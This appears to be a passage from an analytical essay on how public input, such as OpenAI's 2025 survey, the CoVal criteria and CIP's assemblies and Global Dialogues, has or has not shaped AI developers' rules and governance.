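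Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn this disagreement into proposed changes. In one, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments. In the other, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted amendments and tested whether they would bring the rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference.

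OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals. They considered safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that participants had not been asked about. They adopted some proposals, deferred others and set aside the rest.

### What OpenAI changed and what it refused

One amendment concerned political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's results, reproduces the wording. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" unless it exploited a person's or group's characteristics to manipulate them. The new text allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and adds that this applies regardless of topic, politician or party.

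This changed a rule, but only modestly, because it clarified a permission that already existed. OpenAI turned down two larger requests. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a huge scale. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its own intentions but needed more research and better safeguards first.

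In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica for adults after all. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the decision by saying that the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). The survey may have made the decision easier, but OpenAI had wanted to allow erotica before it asked anyone, so it is hard to credit the public with the change. OpenAI also points out that the survey did not ask participants to weigh erotica against children's safety or emotional dependence on chatbots.

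Changing the Model Spec does not by itself change how ChatGPT behaves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explained that training can lag behind the document and that models may behave in unintended ways in new situations. To show an effect on users, OpenAI would need to compare a model's answers to the relevant prompts before and after the amendment.

### What this means for outside conveners

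OpenAI changed a written rule after its own 2025 survey, while CIP's 2023 assembly with the company ended with a general reply. This was probably partly because of what participants were asked to do. The survey asked them to judge answers that fell under particular clauses of an existing document, so OpenAI could edit the document in response to a disagreement. Participants in the 2023 assembly ranked broad concerns, and OpenAI had no single text to amend.

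Access to people inside the company also mattered. The researchers who ran the 2025 survey revised their proposals during the company's internal reviews and could find out what a disputed clause was supposed to mean. The process behind Claude 3's accessibility principle had the same advantage, because five of the seven authors on the paper by Huang and colleagues worked at Anthropic. Two cases are too few to prove anything, but they suggest that an outside organisation should ask for a specific document to amend and a colleague inside the company who can take part in the decision.

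For the survey, OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided which proposals to accept. It didn't ask participants whether the final wording reflected what they had meant. An independent convener could do this in one short session, and could include questions that the company would prefer to leave out. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing its data and the requests it refused, which it had not done in its reply to CIP.

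CIP may have influenced the survey indirectly, since the people involved know each other. In 2025 OpenAI hosted the awards event for CIP's Global Dialogues Challenge. OpenAI's *Democratizing AI* (2025) records that Tyna Eloundou, one of the survey's main contributors, moderated the discussion and that OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig was a judge. But OpenAI does not mention CIP in its account of the survey, and these contacts do not show that OpenAI acted on CIP's work.

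### Further steps in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI published a set of scoring criteria based on the survey. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes 986 prompts with about 15,000 criteria, some prepared in advance and some written by participants. One prompt asks how a manager can legally avoid hiring women. Its criteria include warning about the legal risks and challenging the stereotype behind the request.

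The full version scores an answer by adding up the criteria it meets, then dividing the total by the highest score an answer could achieve. Each criterion contributes its average rating, from −10 to 10, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a prepared criterion an average rating of 6, it contributes 6 × 2, or 12. A criterion that a participant wrote was shown to nobody else, so the same rating contributes only 6. The formula therefore gives participants' own ideas about half the weight of OpenAI's prepared ones at the same rating, though people probably rate their own ideas more generously.

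A shorter version keeps, for each prompt, up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. It is easier to use, but Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. CIP's bridging methods would instead identify criteria that opposing groups both accept.

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part in the original survey. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, matching it on about three-quarters of pairs. On the shorter version, the GPT-5 models generally met about two of the four criteria.

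OpenAI presents this as a way to diagnose differences between models, not as a target. It warns that a higher score isn't always better, because participants' preferences may conflict with safety or intellectual freedom. The warning is sensible, but it also leaves the company free to decide which low scores matter.

In March, OpenAI said it had made many changes to the Model Spec because of public feedback, including "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". Anyone at OpenAI can propose an amendment, and staff from across the company approve the final version. The public can influence the text at several stages but has no vote on it. Anthropic surveyed a very large number of Americans in 2026 but didn't credit a public process with any part of its new constitution.

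### Who chooses the questions

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. Developers have little reason to ask the public whether they should slow down. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI laboratories and national governments. Landemore is familiar with the developers' approach, and OpenAI thanked her in its account of the grant programme.

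The objection clearly applies to CIP's early work. A company that hosts an assembly is likely to offer choices it is willing to reconsider, and these rarely include whether to build the next model. In the 2023 assembly, CIP removed a statement against developing AI because OpenAI's evaluations couldn't address it. The company can also ignore the answers it receives.

The Global Dialogues partly address this problem, because CIP can ask questions in them without a host's approval. In 2026 it asked 1,041 people in 64 countries what they wanted from the wealth that AI creates, and 1,103 people in 69 countries how AI might affect their power as citizens. A product team would be unlikely to submit either question. But when no host has agreed to a question, no host has to respond to the answers, so CIP has less leverage.

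Its other remedy is to get a commitment in advance. CIP's overview of the assemblies mentions "partnership principles" but doesn't specify what a host must accept. Strong principles would let CIP or the participants choose some of the questions, and require the host to respond to every main finding with a decision, a reason and a date.

### Legitimacy without power

Tang admitted in 2023 that a company can look more democratic after consulting people even if it keeps all its power. *Experimental Publics*, a paper on public attempts to find faults in generative AI systems, distinguishes instrumental feedback from deliberative feedback. Roughly, instrumental feedback helps a developer improve its product, while deliberative feedback gives people a part in deciding what the product should be for. OpenAI's scoring criteria mostly fit the instrumental description, as do many of Weval's tests,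 however useful they are.

CIP accepts that gathering opinions isn't enough. Agnew calls an understanding of global perspectives "necessary but insufficient" and proposes evaluations as the way to give those perspectives a technical effect. CIP has also published a Roadmap for Democratic AI, which lists steps organisations could take, from those feasible immediately to more ambitious ones. Another CIP paper, written with Nathan Schneider, covers how AI companies could make their own governance democratic. This was the institutional half of CIP's founding argument, which the assemblies left aside. Democratic governance would answer the objection more fully than better surveys can, but no developer that has hosted CIP is known to have given the public a share of control as a result.

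CIP's most specific goal is for several governments and AI laboratories to use the Global Dialogues and Weval by 2027 in decisions about releasing, buying and overseeing models. It describes success as democratic legitimacy becoming "a routine requirement of deployment". With 2027 about to begin, CIP has partners and working tools but hasn't pointed to a model release that depended on the public's answers.

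The goal would overcome the objection only if a bad result had consequences. If a developer can choose the test, set the pass mark and release a model that fails, a public-input test could give the developer more legitimacy without reducing its power. Procurement is more promising because a government can refuse to buy a model that fails. A single published contract requiring a model to pass would be stronger evidence of influence than a long list of partners.

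### Independence from partners and funders

Landemore's demand that an assembly be independent of laboratories and governments is also a problem for CIP, which has financial and personal ties to AI developers and has staffed teams inside a government institute. Tang's move from the ministry to CIP matters too, because Tang is the main source for the claim that the 2024 poll shaped Taiwan's anti-fraud law, and has repeated it since joining.

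CIP's main safeguards are its refusal of commercial contracts and its editorial control over what it publishes. It also helped create the Independent AI Evaluators Forum, which sets minimum operating standards for outside organisations that test AI models. These standards can help with conflicts of interest in testing, but CIP still needs companies to keep inviting it back.

CIP's published work gives some reassurance. CIP has reported that more people distrust AI companies than trust them, that most models failed Sri Lankan voters, and that the AI judges its own platform relies on are unreliable. It would probably have left these findings out if it were mainly trying to please its partners.

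The risk is greater when CIP describes its own influence, because CIP and its partners benefit from saying a collaboration worked. An outside researcher could interview the people at Meta, Cohere and the two safety institutes who received the results, and publish what they changed in response and which results they ignored.
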